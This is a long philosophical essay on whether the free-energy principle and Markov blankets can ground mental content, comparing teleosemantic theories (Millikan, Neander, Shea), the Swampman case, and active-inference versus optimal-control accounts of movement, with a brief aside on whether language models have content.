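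In the first of two replies to Bruineberg and colleagues, Ramstead (2021) argues in *The empire strikes back* that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object in different settings. A Markov blanket can belong to a static network or to a system that changes over time, just as 1 is the same number whether we are working with whole numbers or real numbers. Bruineberg and colleagues can accept this, because a shared definition doesn't justify treating a set of variables as the edge of an organism.

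Ramstead also replies that the free-energy principle belongs to physics, not metaphysics. He recommends an instrumentalist view, on which scientific models are useful fictions. Scientists use blankets to model the boundaries of living things, and they can test and improve those models against data. When they attribute a model to an organism, they describe a physical system as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory states. On this view, he sees "no robust philosophical difference" between inference with a model and inference within one.

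This is a reasonable defence of the physics, but it weakens the theory of meaning that he and his colleagues had proposed a year earlier. They had said that the content is the organism's own because the organism uses the generative model. If that use is itself part of a scientist's useful fiction, so is the content, which makes it something close to Egan's gloss.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr define a "thing" by stipulation as whatever has a Markov blanket. A stipulation can fix which system we are talking about, but it can't show that the organism itself maintains the boundary we have chosen. In *The Emperor Is Naked*, a response to 35 commentaries on their article, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) still separate the question of whether the two kinds of blanket are the same from the question of what Friston blankets can explain. They also criticise the indiscriminate use of both Markov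 blankets and the free-energy principle.

### Tanned skin and stones

A suntan reliably reflects past sunshine, but we don't ordinarily say that it represents the sun. On the free-energy account, it is hard to deny that it does. We can treat the strength of the sunlight as the external state, the dose of ultraviolet radiation at the skin's surface as the blanket, and the amount of pigment as the internal state. Each history of doses corresponds to an average amount of pigment and a probability distribution over recent sunshine. The pigment then encodes a belief about the sun, by the same rule that gave the pond cell its belief about sugar. We also can't exclude the tan on the grounds that it does nothing, because pigment shields the cells beneath it from further radiation.

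A stone on a riverbank raises the same problem. Its surface lies between its core and the air, and its core tends to be warm after warm weather. The sun heats the stone every day and the stone loses heat every night, so it isn't at equilibrium with its surroundings. The original derivation concerned things that stay far from equilibrium, but that restriction doesn't clearly exclude the stone. The path version doesn't require a steady state, and its proponents apply it to stones.

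Proponents could draw a further condition for meaning from their own classification of systems. In their paper on path integrals, Friston and colleagues suggest that only "strange" systems, which we can describe as inferring their own actions, may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour. Stones and patches of skin presumably don't qualify. This may explain why a stone is not an agent, but it doesn't explain why the temperature of its core isn't about the weather. The pairing between internal and external states, which was supposed to be the source of meaning, is the same in both kinds of system.

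*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) proposes a stricter test. It treats inference as a matter of interpretation, somewhat as the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats belief, but requires the interpretation to be consistent with the physics. An interpreter assigns a probability distribution to each physical state of the system. When the system changes state, the assigned distribution must change as Bayesian reasoning requires. Whether a proposed interpretation passes this test is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

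Requiring consistency rules out many fanciful interpretations, but it still lets us interpret a stone as a reasoner. Suppose we assign the stone a model on which its surroundings send it no information about some hidden cause. A good reasoner with that model would never change its estimate, and we can assign the stone an estimate that never changes. To reject this interpretation, we need a reason to prefer some models to others, and consistency alone doesn't provide one.

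Ramstead and colleagues could also reply that they require external states to help produce adaptive behaviour. This requirement excludes the stone, for which nothing is adaptive, but may not exclude the tan, which protects the skin. More importantly, "adaptive" is a biological notion that the two information geometries don't contain. If having content depends on this notion, the mathematics is at most part of the theory of meaning.

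The remaining option is to accept that everything the mathematics describes has content. Friston, Da Costa and Parr say that the free energy principle describes anything that exists, because anything that exists has a Markov blanket. Researchers have described the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, in a similar way. But if everything has content, having content can't distinguish the cells that represent edges from those that don't.

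### How a correct posterior could be a mistake

Someone who mistakes a stripe in a stair carpet for the edge of a step has misrepresented the stairs. The free-energy account can hardly account for such mistakes if it defines the encoded belief as the correct posterior given the blanket state. On that definition, the pond cell always has the belief that its evidence supports. Noise may make the belief inaccurate without anything in the cell having gone wrong.

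Noisy signals already pose a problem for Ramstead and colleagues' suggestion that high free energy could indicate error, and deliberate deception poses a harder one. Suppose an experimenter removes most of the sugar, lowering its level to −2, and adds just enough sweetener to hold the receptors at their usual activity of 0. The cell's belief is centred on 0, far from the true sugar level, but its free energy is about 1.27, the lowest possible under the original model.

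Comparing the cell's hypothesis with others doesn't reveal the deception either. A normal sugar level is a simpler explanation of normal receptor activity than a sweetener that exactly compensates for the sugar's absence. Unless the cell has other evidence, the comparison favours the false hypothesis.

A defender could say that the deception will show up later, when the cell runs short of energy, its sensory states become unusual and its free energy rises. That rise would only be a delayed symptom of error, because the cell's belief was already false while its free energy was low. The missing sugar made the belief false, so a theory that treats external states as fictive has to appeal to the real sugar and explain why the belief was about that.

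Friston, Da Costa and Parr leave some room for error by distinguishing exact from approximate inference. In exact inference, the belief equals the posterior by stipulation. In approximate inference, the theorist chooses a family of probability distributions, such as bell curves, and treats the internal states as specifying a member of that family. The resulting belief may differ from the posterior, and the divergence between them looks like a measure of error.

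Suppose the cell's receptors respond equally weakly to very high and very low sugar. Weak activity then supports a posterior with two equal peaks. If the peaks are well separated, the bell curve with the lowest free energy fits one of them and ignores the other, so the cell might "believe" the sugar is high when its evidence leaves both possibilities open. The divergence between the bell curve and the posterior is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. But a theorist who allowed distributions with two peaks could assign the same cell the correct posterior and reduce the divergence to zero. Whether the cell is in error therefore depends on which distributions the theorist allows, even though the cell is the same in both cases.

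Friston, Da Costa and Parr also point out that the size of the divergence does not affect the dynamics as long as it is the same everywhere. A belief could therefore be very far from the posterior without changing what the system does. This makes the approximation harmless for the purposes of physics, but it also means that a theory of meaning cannot easily use this kind of error to explain why mistaken organisms fail.

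### What "as if" can establish

Proponents often answer such objections by saying that a system only looks as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations. Philosophers disagree about how much proponents concede by saying this. In a 2024 summary of their article on the "literalist fallacy", Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff argue that many writers concede too much. The fallacy is to assume that a realist must think organisms literally embody a model's mathematical structure, and then to conclude that the model is only a useful fiction because they don't. They cite Ramstead and colleagues' 2020 paper as an example, because it describes models as "true enough" but not literally true. They reply that realists have always allowed that a simplified model can be partly true. They take the success of active inference models of eye movements as initial evidence for realism.

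They are right that simplification doesn't turn a model into fiction, but a model can be partly true and still be wrong about meaning. It might correctly describe when the eyes move and which signals make them move, while the "beliefs" it describes are part of the simplification. In the introduction to *The Idealized Mind*, Kirchhoff defends scientific realism about models in cognitive science but denies that representation and computation, as these models describe them, have any counterpart in the brain.

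*The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston's commentary on the book, explains "as if" as a mathematical equivalence. We can describe the activity of large groups of neurons as physical change or as inference under a generative model, and Friston takes the second description to be exact at a suitable scale. He compares this to describing the moon's motion. An astronomer can do so exactly by treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, although someone landing there needs to know where the craters are.

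Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, agrees that an exact description is available, but only because it describes the moon as moving in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the free-energy principle to Galileo's claim that a ball released on one side of a U-shaped track will rise to the same height on the other. Real balls meet friction and air resistance, so the law holds only in an idealised model. Kirchhoff does not think this discredits Friston, since much good physics also holds only in idealised models.

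Kirchhoff has the stronger argument about the moon. The real moon is slightly irregular, which affects its motion, so describing it as a perfect sphere is extremely accurate but not exact. Choosing a coarser scale can make such details negligible without making the idealisation true. But even an exact description would not settle the question of meaning. Wolfgang Stegemann, a reader who commented on Kirchhoff's introduction, objected that neglecting friction simplifies a physical quantity we already understand, whereas calling neural activity a representation introduces a different kind of notion.

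Optics provides a simpler case of two equivalent descriptions. When light passes from air into water, it bends. We can calculate its path from the law of refraction or by finding the route that takes the least time, and both methods give the same answer. Although the light behaves as if it had compared the routes and chosen the fastest, nobody takes this as evidence that it has beliefs about the water.

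A mathematical equivalence between neural dynamics and inference can show that describing a system as having beliefs is consistent and predicts the same behaviour as the physical description. Theorists can also use it to work out which probability distribution to assign to which state. But because both descriptions predict the same behaviour, no observation of that behaviour could favour one over the other. The equivalence also cannot show that the variable η stands for sugar rather than something else that varies in the same way, or that the cell has made a mistake when the sugar is missing. Those claims depend on what the state does for the organism and how it came to do it.

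## How a history of action could fix what a state means

Ramstead and colleagues (2020) say that organisms acquire semantic contents through their histories of active inference, which are missing from the mathematics. In these past exchanges, the organisms acted to bring about the sensations they preferred.

A history can explain how something came to be as it is. A locksmith's work explains the shape of a key, but a key that got the same shape by accident would open the same door. A history can also be part of what makes something the thing it is. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, because the central bank didn't issue it. History can settle whether a cell's chemistry means sugar or something that merely varies with sugar only if it is part of what gives the chemistry its content, but the free-energy derivation treats history only as an explanation of how that content arose.

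### What a steady state leaves out

A system loses information about its past as it settles into a steady state, so the steady-state density does not show how the system reached it. For example, a system's value might drift back towards 0 at a rate equal to its distance from 0, with some random noise. If one such system starts at 10 and another at −10, their expected values after a time t are 10e⁻ᵗ and −10e⁻ᵗ. By t = 10 these differ by less than 0.001, and the two systems have practically the same distribution.

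The same thing can happen with organisms. Suppose rotting leaves in two ponds release both sugar and a mineral. A single-celled organism in each pond needs both substances and finds them by swimming towards a by-product of the rot. The first cell's ancestors had plenty of the mineral wherever they went, so this behaviour helped them survive because it led them to sugar. The second cell's ancestors had plenty of sugar, and the same behaviour helped them because it led to the mineral. Today the cells and their ponds are exactly alike. The cells have the same steady-state density and the same pairing of internal states with probabilities, so on the free-energy account they have the same content. Anyone who thinks that the first cell's chemistry means sugar and the second's means the mineral has to add the premise that the past itself helps to fix content.

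Restating the theory in terms of paths doesn't supply this premise, because the two cells also share the same probabilities over paths. Appealing to the traces that learning leaves in an organism's internal states doesn't supply it either, because the present trace would then determine the content, and an accident could have produced the same trace.

### Functions as a record of what worked

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), teleosemantic theories derive the standards for correct representation from functions. Most of them identify a trait's function with whatever natural selection or a similar process favoured it for doing. A trait keeps its function even when it fails to perform it. For example, a pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

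Ruth Millikan's version starts from how past users of a signal benefited from it. She treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, which may be two animals or two parts of one animal. For example, when a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Diving after a splash helped the ancestors of today's beavers because there was sometimes danger at that place and time, so on her account the splash means that there is danger here and now. If a beaver splashes at a floating log, the signal is false. Most splashes could be false alarms, as long as enough past ones coincided with real danger to make diving beneficial overall.

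This approach can explain why the pond cell is in error when an experimenter replaces its sugar with sweetener, even though the error does not show up in its free energy. Responding to their receptors benefited the cell's ancestors because sugar was present, and sweetener would not have fed them, so on Millikan's theory the cell's state is false. The mathematics of the blanket is symmetrical, but Millikan's theory gives the relation between the cell's state and the sugar a direction, because no process ever favoured sugar levels for tracking cells.

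Karen Neander started from the producer's side and asked what selection had favoured a sensory system for responding to. If selection favoured a visual system because it goes into a certain state in response to red surfaces, that state represents red. The system also responds to the light those surfaces reflect, but selection favoured that response as a means of responding to the surfaces. By the same reasoning, an edge-sensitive cell can represent an edge in the scene rather than the pattern on the retina.

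Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, about which these two theories disagree. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This happens to keep them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state means that there are no snorf here, while Neander's implies that it means that something is red. Pietroski finds Millikan's interpretation implausible because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would eagerly walk up to a red flag in a crowd of them, but Millikan accepts it.

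Both theories start from the same complete history of the kimu. They would also disagree about the two ponds, because on Neander's theory both cells respond to the same by-product and so represent the same thing. A theorist who appeals to history must therefore still say which part of it determines what a state represents, and Ramstead and colleagues don't say this.

### Learning within a lifetime

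Fred Dretske found part of the relevant history in the animal's own life. He started from the idea that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. It is unclear whether this is a case of misrepresentation, because the magnets' function may be to indicate the safe sediment or only the local magnetic field. If it is the field, they worked perfectly.

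Dretske answered in 1986 that a state has definite content only if the animal can learn new signs of the same thing. Suppose an animal found safe sediment by its magnets, then learned to find it by dim light, and could go on to learn other signs. Its internal state would have no fixed list of nearby signs to represent, so the best candidate for its content would be the sediment. Philosophers still dispute whether this solves the problem. It also implies, awkwardly, that innate perceptual states have no definite content, and Dretske later seems to have dropped the learning requirement as a general one.

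Nicholas Shea's theory combines learning with natural selection and survival. For Shea, the contents of internal states explain how a system performs its task functions. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, in response to various inputs and in various conditions. In addition, a process must have stabilised the outcome, which means that its past effects help to explain why the system still tends to produce it. Natural selection can do this, as can learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. (Shea also allows functions that come from deliberate design, but these presuppose a designer's thoughts and so can't explain where content first comes from.)

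Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, works through the case of a rat that sets off from a location L in a maze and takes an efficient route to food. A particular place cell fires as it starts. The firing correlates with several conditions:

- The rat is at L.
- The rat is at a place with a small black dot on the floor.
- The rat is at a place where certain landmarks are visible at certain angles to one another.

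Suppose the cell's firing raises the probability that the rat is at L from 0.1 to 0.9. If the dot and the arrangement of landmarks occur only at L, the firing raises their probabilities by the same amount, so correlation can't settle what the cell represents. But the rat reached the food because it set off in that direction from L, not because of the dot. Since finding food reinforced the whole routine, the cell represents L.

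Egan objects that many objective relations hold between the cell and the maze, and that Shea's preference for direct causes of reinforcement reflects a theorist's interests. Shea replies that it is a biological fact which conditions caused the reinforcement. I think Shea has the stronger argument, because an experimenter could test his claim. The same route still leads to food if someone wipes away the dot, but not if the rat starts somewhere other than L. Egan can still ask why causes of reinforcement should determine meaning. Shea answers that they explain why some outcomes count as successes, which a list of correlations doesn't. He admits that some indeterminacy remains, such as whether a frog's state is about flies or nutritious flying objects.

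Shea's conditions also exclude some things that the free-energy account lets in. A stone's core temperature follows the weather, but no past success explains why the stone still behaves that way. A suntan is harder to exclude because tanning protects the skin and evolution presumably favoured it. If only ultraviolet light triggered tanning, tanning would fail the test of robustness. But that test is not very demanding, since a flower that closes in response to either cold or darkness would pass it, and some critics think Shea's requirements are too weak.

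### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman greets Davidson's friends and appears to discuss philosophy with them. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from selection and learning, his brain states have no functions and represent nothing, a conclusion many people find hard to believe.

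Defenders of teleosemantics have two main replies. Millikan and Neander compare representation to water. People in 1700 could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but since water is H₂O, there couldn't be any. Likewise, if representation is by nature a historical kind, we can imagine a Swampman with thoughts, but one could not exist. David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory about the actual world, where there are no swampmen. In *Functions and mental representation*, Sebastián (2017) challenges such replies by describing how genetic engineers could produce human-like individuals who were not the product of natural selection in the required sense. He concludes that representation should not depend on such selection.

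Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, accepts that we can't simply assume that Swampman has representations, but uses him to test whether explanations that appeal to representations need a history of selection. Neuroscientists often test whether a brain area contributes to a task by disabling it and checking whether the animal can still perform the task in the same way. Richmond similarly removes selection history to see whether the scientific explanation still works. He imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both teams would build equally good models of how their subject remembers and finds his way around. If so, explanations that appeal to representations don't need a history of selection.

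This argument is strong on how a capacity works but weaker on what counts as getting something wrong. Shea illustrates the problem with a simpler swamp creature, a small robot thrown together by an earthquake in a workshop. The robot moves along a bench and stops at a certain point, until a random event changes an internal setting, after which it stops somewhere else. Nothing about the robot determines whether it is now making a mistake or has acquired a new goal. But if there is a charger at the original point and the robot recharged there before the change, it is now failing, because those earlier visits are part of the reason it is still running.

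Richmond can say that scientists define success without appealing to selection, for example as reaching a place more often than chance would predict. But someone has to choose the place. If the experimenters choose it, whether the robot has made an error depends on their purposes. This is close to Egan's view that content is a gloss. Richmond's argument therefore supports deflationists as much as it supports realists who want to do without history.

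Shea's robot also shows that the history need not be long. Swampman's states would have no content when he first left the swamp, but they would start to acquire it as soon as the consequences of his actions shaped what he did next. This is much easier to accept than the view that he could live among friends for forty years without ever having a thought.

Cao, in *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, tries to avoid even this short delay. She proposes that a trait's function is what it is currently under selection pressure to do, however it came about. These pressures come from the present environment, so Swampman could have functions from the start. Shea objects to defining functions by what would be beneficial in the future, because almost anything would help an organism in some circumstances. Cao's appeal to the actual environment limits which benefits count, but it doesn't distinguish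 the two pond cells, which are under the same pressures to find both sugar and the mineral.

Of these proposals, Cao's fits most naturally with a steady-state density, since both concern the present. But the selection pressure it appeals to depends on how well an organism does in a given condition, whereas the density specifies only how often the organism is in that condition.

### Joining selected functions to free energy

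Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, argue that the gap between steady state and history is smaller than it looks. They claim that any system that meets the conditions of the free-energy principle also has a proper function, Millikan's term for an effect that helps to explain why a thing exists. Functions of this kind usually require ancestors. Mann and Pain find ancestors in the system's own past:

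1. A system at steady state keeps returning to states it has been in before.
2. We can treat the system at each moment as a separate individual, which they call a time-stage.
3. When the system returns to an earlier state, the new stage resembles the old one because of the laws that govern how the system changes. On Mann and Pain's reading, this makes it a "reproduction" in Millikan's sense, and the earlier stage is its ancestor.
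4. The ancestors' effects on their surroundings helped to keep the system within its characteristic states, whereas something like a drop of ink in water disperses.
5. Those effects therefore help to explain why the present stage exists, and producing them is its proper function.

Millikan's account then applies to a Markov blanket, with the sensory states as the producer, the internal states as the signal and the active states as the consumer. An internal state represents whatever must be true of the outside world for the resulting action to succeed. Suppose an animal moves south when there is a predator to the north. Its internal state then represents danger in the north, because moving south helps only if the danger is there.

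A history of action can distinguish signals from mere correlations, which pairing states with probabilities cannot do alone. Mann and Pain point out that any two correlated things can encode distributions over each other in this mathematical sense. If more drivers wear coats in places where it rains, and rain causes crashes, then the locations of coat-wearers "model" the locations of crashes. But nobody uses the coats to avoid crashing, so they are not a signal in Millikan's sense.

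The weak point is the idea that a thing can be its own ancestor. A reviewer complained that this stretches Millikan's notion almost too far, and Mann and Pain agree. They therefore make only a conditional claim that if things that merely persist can have functions because of what they did in the past, then systems that obey the free-energy principle have them. But a stone on a riverbank loses heat every night, which keeps it from getting steadily hotter, and it returns to much the same temperatures each day. The argument about time-stages seems to imply that the stone has the function of warming the air. To exclude the stone, Mann and Pain would need a stricter account of what it takes for a system's actions to maintain it, and the free-energy principle doesn't contain one.

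Persistence and reproduction can also conflict. In some spider species, the male mates even though the female will then eat him. Mann and Pain acknowledge that Millikan regards reproduction as an organism's ultimate function, while Friston says that every system minimises free energy. They suggest that reproducing can be described as a means to minimising free energy, or the reverse, but the male spider's behaviour makes sense only if we consider his offspring as well as his own steady state.

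Mann and Pain argue that Swampman doesn't minimise free energy at the moment of his creation, because he has no past trajectory from which to construct the probabilities that define free energy. On their view, as he moves around and survives, a record of his sensory states builds up, and he gradually comes under the free energy principle and gains functions.

This treats the steady-state density as a tally of where a system has been. But in the 2020 derivation, the density follows from the equations that govern the system's motion, and Swampman obeys the same equations as Davidson. If he also had the same surroundings, he would have the same density from the start. A proponent of the 2020 theory has to choose between these readings. History adds nothing to content if the density depends only on present dynamics. It matters if the density is a tally, but a tally records only how often each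 state occurred, not which actions led to food.

### Accounts that start from action

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, agrees that meaning depends on action but thinks it concerns what an organism could do next. In his account, representation begins when an organism anticipates how a possible interaction would go. A walker who expects one step too many anticipates support for the foot, and discovers the mistake from the jolt on landing. This matters to Bickhard because an organism can learn from an error only if it can detect it. He also objects that historical theories give content no role in behaviour. Only an organism's present condition can affect what it does, so if content depends on the past, the difference in content between Swampman and Davidson cannot affect how they behave.

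Bickhard's anticipations resemble the predicted sensations of active inference, and his account of function starts from something similar to the free-energy principle. A candle flame helps to maintain itself by melting and vaporising more wax. A bacterium is more flexible, because it changes direction when conditions get worse. On his view, something is functional if it helps to keep such a system going. This explains why errors are bad for the organism without appealing to its ancestors. It is less clear how specific the resulting contents are. A pond cell that swims on may anticipate a stronger receptor signal, a supply of sugar or continued survival. If an experimenter has replaced the sugar with sweetener, the cell can get the stronger signal but no sugar, and fail to survive.

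Hutto and Satne (2015) use evolutionary history but draw a more modest conclusion. They distinguish being directed at something from having content about it. Natural selection can explain why an animal's behaviour targets food, since its ancestors survived by responding to food in that way. But they deny that this gives the animal content about the food that could be true or false. Like Hutto and Myin, they hold that such content comes only with shared social practices, in which people can correct one another.

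Given this distinction, teleosemantics has to justify the step from failure to falsehood. A heart that stops pumping has failed to perform its function, but it hasn't misrepresented anything. Millikan can answer that a representation belongs to a family of related states that have to vary with external conditions for their consumer to succeed. The direction of a honeybee's dance, for instance, has to vary with the direction of the nectar. Hutto and Satne can accept this and still call it directedness rather than content. The remaining disagreement is partly about how strictly to use the word "content". Ramstead and colleagues are closer to Hutto and Satne than their talk of semantics suggests, because they concede that the contents they derive are neither true nor false.

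Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, looks for the beginnings of meaning in value. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, he proposes that neuroscientists start from relations between an organism and its surroundings that matter to the organism, for example because they are good or bad for its continued existence. This approach would replace attempts to match patterns of firing to represented contents, and would turn questions about neural meaning into more tractable questions about adaptive behaviour, learning and evolution.

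Mitchell's starting point distinguishes what is good for an organism from what is usual for it. The free-energy principle tends to equate the two, because it treats an organism's characteristic states as the ones it prefers. But an animal with a chronic injury may spend most of its life in pain, and the frequency of the pain doesn't make it good for the animal. A theorist could reply that the relevant density describes healthy members of the species, but that reply relies on facts about which animals count as healthy, and probably about the past success of their kind. Value alone doesn't determine content either, since food and warmth are both good for an animal, and a state that marked something only as good wouldn't distinguish them.

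The same disagreement over action extends to language models. Pezzulo and colleagues (2024) argue that living things acquire meaning through active exchange with the world, whereas generative AI learns passively from data. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that language models have intrinsic content, which doesn't depend on outside interpreters, and, as Sprevak and Fallon report, that models don't need sensorimotor grounding or embodied contact with the world to have it. Models now also work as agents that run programs, use websites and respond to the results, so the contrast between active organisms and passive models doesn't always hold. A more useful question is whether the consequences of a model's actions shape its later behaviour, and whether those consequences matter to the model itself. On Shea's theory, training that rewards successful actions could stabilise functions and so help to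 give internal states content. Cao extends her account of present pressures to trained networks. Bickhard would require more, because a model doesn't usually keep itself in existence by completing a task.

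## Movement produced by predicted sensations instead of motor commands

If states get their meaning from a history of successful action, it would be circular to explain action by states that already have meaning. Many theories of movement seem to have this problem. They hold that the brain sends commands to the muscles, and a command seems to have content because it specifies what to do. Ramstead and colleagues (2020) appeal instead to active inference, on which the brain predicts how a movement will feel and reflexes make the prediction come true. This raises the questions of whether a prediction can replace a command and, if it can, whether it is itself a kind of command.

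### One reach in two models

A person reaching for a cup could move their hand along infinitely many paths, and many patterns of muscle activity could produce each path. Yet *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of computational models of movement, notes that people reach in remarkably similar ways across attempts and from person to person. Optimal control theory, which neuroscientists borrowed from engineering, explains this with a cost function. The function gives each possible movement a number that might rise with effort, jerkiness or distance from the cup. According to the theory, the brain selects the movement with the lowest number.

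Hipólito, Baltieri and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied skillful performance*, describe the standard model as a loop:

1. A controller, also called an inverse model, works backwards from the desired position of the hand to the muscle activity that would put it there at the lowest cost. Its output is the motor command.
2. The arm carries out the command, which changes what the person sees and feels.
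3. A copy of the command, the efference copy, goes to a forward model, which predicts the sensations that the command should produce.
4. A state estimator combines this prediction with the actual sensations to work out where the arm is. The controller uses the result to choose the next command.

The controller has the hardest task. It must convert the cup's position in the room into a command that specifies how much each muscle should stretch or contract. Many patterns of muscle activity put the hand in the same place, so the goal alone doesn't determine the right command.

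In active inference, the brain has an easier task than working out motor commands. When a person reaches for a cup, the generative model predicts what they will see and feel with their hand at the cup, and the brain sends the predicted feeling, called the proprioceptive prediction, down the spinal cord. In *Predictions not commands*, Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) compare what happens next to the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the tap stretches the thigh muscle. Stretch sensors in the muscle excite motor neurons in the spinal cord, which make the muscle contract until the sensors return to their original state. Adams and colleagues propose that a new prediction from the brain can cause the same contraction by creating a mismatch between the expected and actual signals from the muscle. The reflex then removes the mismatch by moving the limb.

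| | Optimal control | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| What selects the movement | A cost function | Prior beliefs about the sensations to come |
| What the brain sends to the spinal cord | A command to the muscles | A prediction of how the arm will feel |
| What turns the goal into muscle activity | The inverse model | Reflexes in the spinal cord |
| What predicts the sensory results | A forward model that receives a copy of the command | The same generative model that predicts how the arm will feel |

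The same scheme can handle goals that concern other senses. *Active inference and speech motor control* applies it to talking. If a speaker's voice doesn't sound as predicted, the auditory error can move the tongue only by changing the prediction of how the mouth will feel, and reflexes then act on that prediction.

According to Adams and colleagues, a command drives a muscle and shouldn't depend on the commands to other muscles, whereas a prediction concerns the consequences of a movement. The muscle activity needed to produce those consequences depends on where the limb is, so something still has to convert the prediction into muscle activity. They say that "peripheral proprioceptive prediction errors are (or become) motor commands". Both models therefore include signals that specify muscle activity, but they differ in where the nervous system produces those signals and how much the brain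 has to calculate first. The philosopher Andy Clark, quoted in *Predictive coding and motor control*, prefers to say that predictions implement motor commands rather than replace them.

### Reasons for giving up the controller

Friston criticised optimal control in a 2011 paper, *What Is Optimal about Motor Control?*, and Hipólito and colleagues develop his case. They object that the standard model separates estimating where the arm is from deciding how to move it. Designing the two separately is provably optimal only if the system is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, and bodies often violate these assumptions. The standard model also leaves out actions taken to reduce uncertainty, such as patting a bedside table in the dark to find one's glasses. Hipólito and colleagues acknowledge a possible exception in later work by Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan, so the objection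 counts more against a common simplification than against the idea that the brain minimises costs.

They also argue that a value function, which assigns a single number to each state, can explain why a system moves towards better states but not why it circulates among equally good ones. This argument is less convincing, because walking is cyclical and engineers routinely generate walking movements by minimising the effort needed to keep up a given speed.

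The appeal to reflexes is stronger because reflexes remove the need to calculate muscle activity in detail, but they can do this without predictions. In Anatol Feldman's threshold control theory, the brain sets the muscle length at which the stretch reflex begins to act, and the arm settles where the muscle's force balances the load. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to their own view, but point out that Feldman's threshold isn't a prediction and that departures from it aren't prediction errors. So the brain could move the arm by adjusting reflexes without predicting anything. The case for predictions needs more support, such as evidence that the signal that moves the arm also prepares the brain for what the person is about to see and feel.

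### The action equation

In active inference, action changes in whatever direction lowers free energy. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, point out that action can do this only by changing sensory signals. For a single joint, this gives

ȧ = −∂F/∂a = −(∂s/∂a) Π ε

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **a** is action, here the activity of the muscles that bend the elbow, and **ȧ** is the rate at which it changes.
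- **F** is free energy.
- **s** is the proprioceptive signal, here the felt angle of the elbow.
- **ε** is the prediction error, the felt angle minus the predicted angle.
- **Π** is the precision of that error, which *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* writes out explicitly in its version of the equation.
- **∂s/∂a** is the amount by which the felt angle changes when muscle activity changes.

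The wiring of the spinal cord can supply the last term, even though that term might seem to require knowledge of the body. A muscle's stretch sensors connect to the motor neurons that shorten that muscle, so the reflex acts in the right direction without any calculation.

Suppose the brain predicts that the elbow will be bent at 90°, but signals from the arm indicate 60°. The brain averages the two, weighting each by its precision (one divided by its variance). If the prediction has a precision of 4 and the sensory signal a precision of 1, the resulting belief is (4 × 90 + 1 × 60)/5 = 84°. If the precisions are swapped, it is 66°.

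If the brain now sends the 84° belief to the spinal cord as its prediction, the error is 60 − 84 = −24. With Π and ∂s/∂a both equal to 1, ȧ is 24, so muscle activity increases and the elbow bends. Once the felt angle matches the prediction, the error is zero and the equation no longer changes muscle activity.

A state estimator in optimal control could do the same averaging, but its 90° would be the forward model's forecast of the result of a command that the controller had already sent. In active inference, the brain has sent no command and expects 90° because that is where the arm is going to be.

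### Why the brain has to discount felt stillness

As with the walker's leg on the stairs, the brain has to discount signals that the arm is still. If it trusts them, it believes the elbow is at 66°, and the reflex has to remove an error of only 6° instead of 24°. Suppose the reflex moves the elbow at 10° per second for each degree of error, and the brain keeps updating its belief as the arm moves. After a tenth of a second, the elbow will have reached about 76.5° if the brain discounts the signals, but only 65.4° if it trusts them. A brief intention to move would therefore barely shift the arm if the brain trusted the signals.

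Brown and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation of an agent that produces a force. They gave the agent a prior belief that an internal cause of force would rise briefly, and varied how much its sensory precision fell during the movement. When precision fell a lot, the agent predicted the force and then produced it. When precision fell only slightly, the agent inferred with high confidence that nothing was happening and produced little force. Across a range of settings, movement reached about half its full size when the prior belief and the senses had equal precision.

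Athletes sometimes "choke" when they pay close attention to a well-practised movement. One proposed explanation is that attention raises the precision of the signals from the limb, so the brain corrects the prediction that was supposed to move the limb.

In the elbow example, precision appears in the action equation as well as in the belief. If both use the same sensory precision, the initial push on the muscles is the same whether the brain discounts the sensory signals (1 × 24) or trusts them (4 × 6), because lowering sensory precision strengthens the prediction but weakens the reflex. At least in this simple case, the brain has to discount the signals that would revise its belief while keeping the reflex responsive. This is possible, since Adams and colleagues describe pathways that adjust the sensitivity of reflexes, including neurons that tune the muscles' stretch sensors, but it requires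 two separate precision settings, and the equation has only one.

Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, argues that this discounting is a regular and useful error. The signals from a resting arm are no less reliable just before a movement than they were a minute earlier, but the brain treats them as less reliable. If Wiese is right, the account of action given by Ramstead and colleagues requires misrepresentation. However, they define an encoded belief as the correct posterior and leave misrepresentation as an unsolved problem.

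A deflationist could reply that the brain has merely turned down the gain on some of its inputs, and that calling the low gain a false estimate of reliability is a gloss. This is a good reply, but it applies equally to calling the descending signal a prediction.

*Action Prevents Error* proposes a different remedy, in which action prevents prediction errors from arising instead of cancelling them afterwards. It argues that this view is compatible with optimal feedback control. If a movement can begin without an error to cancel, the brain has less need to ignore accurate evidence. But on this view active inference also loses much of what made it distinctive, since simple reflexes that respond to errors would no longer explain how movements start.

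### Preferences as expected sensations

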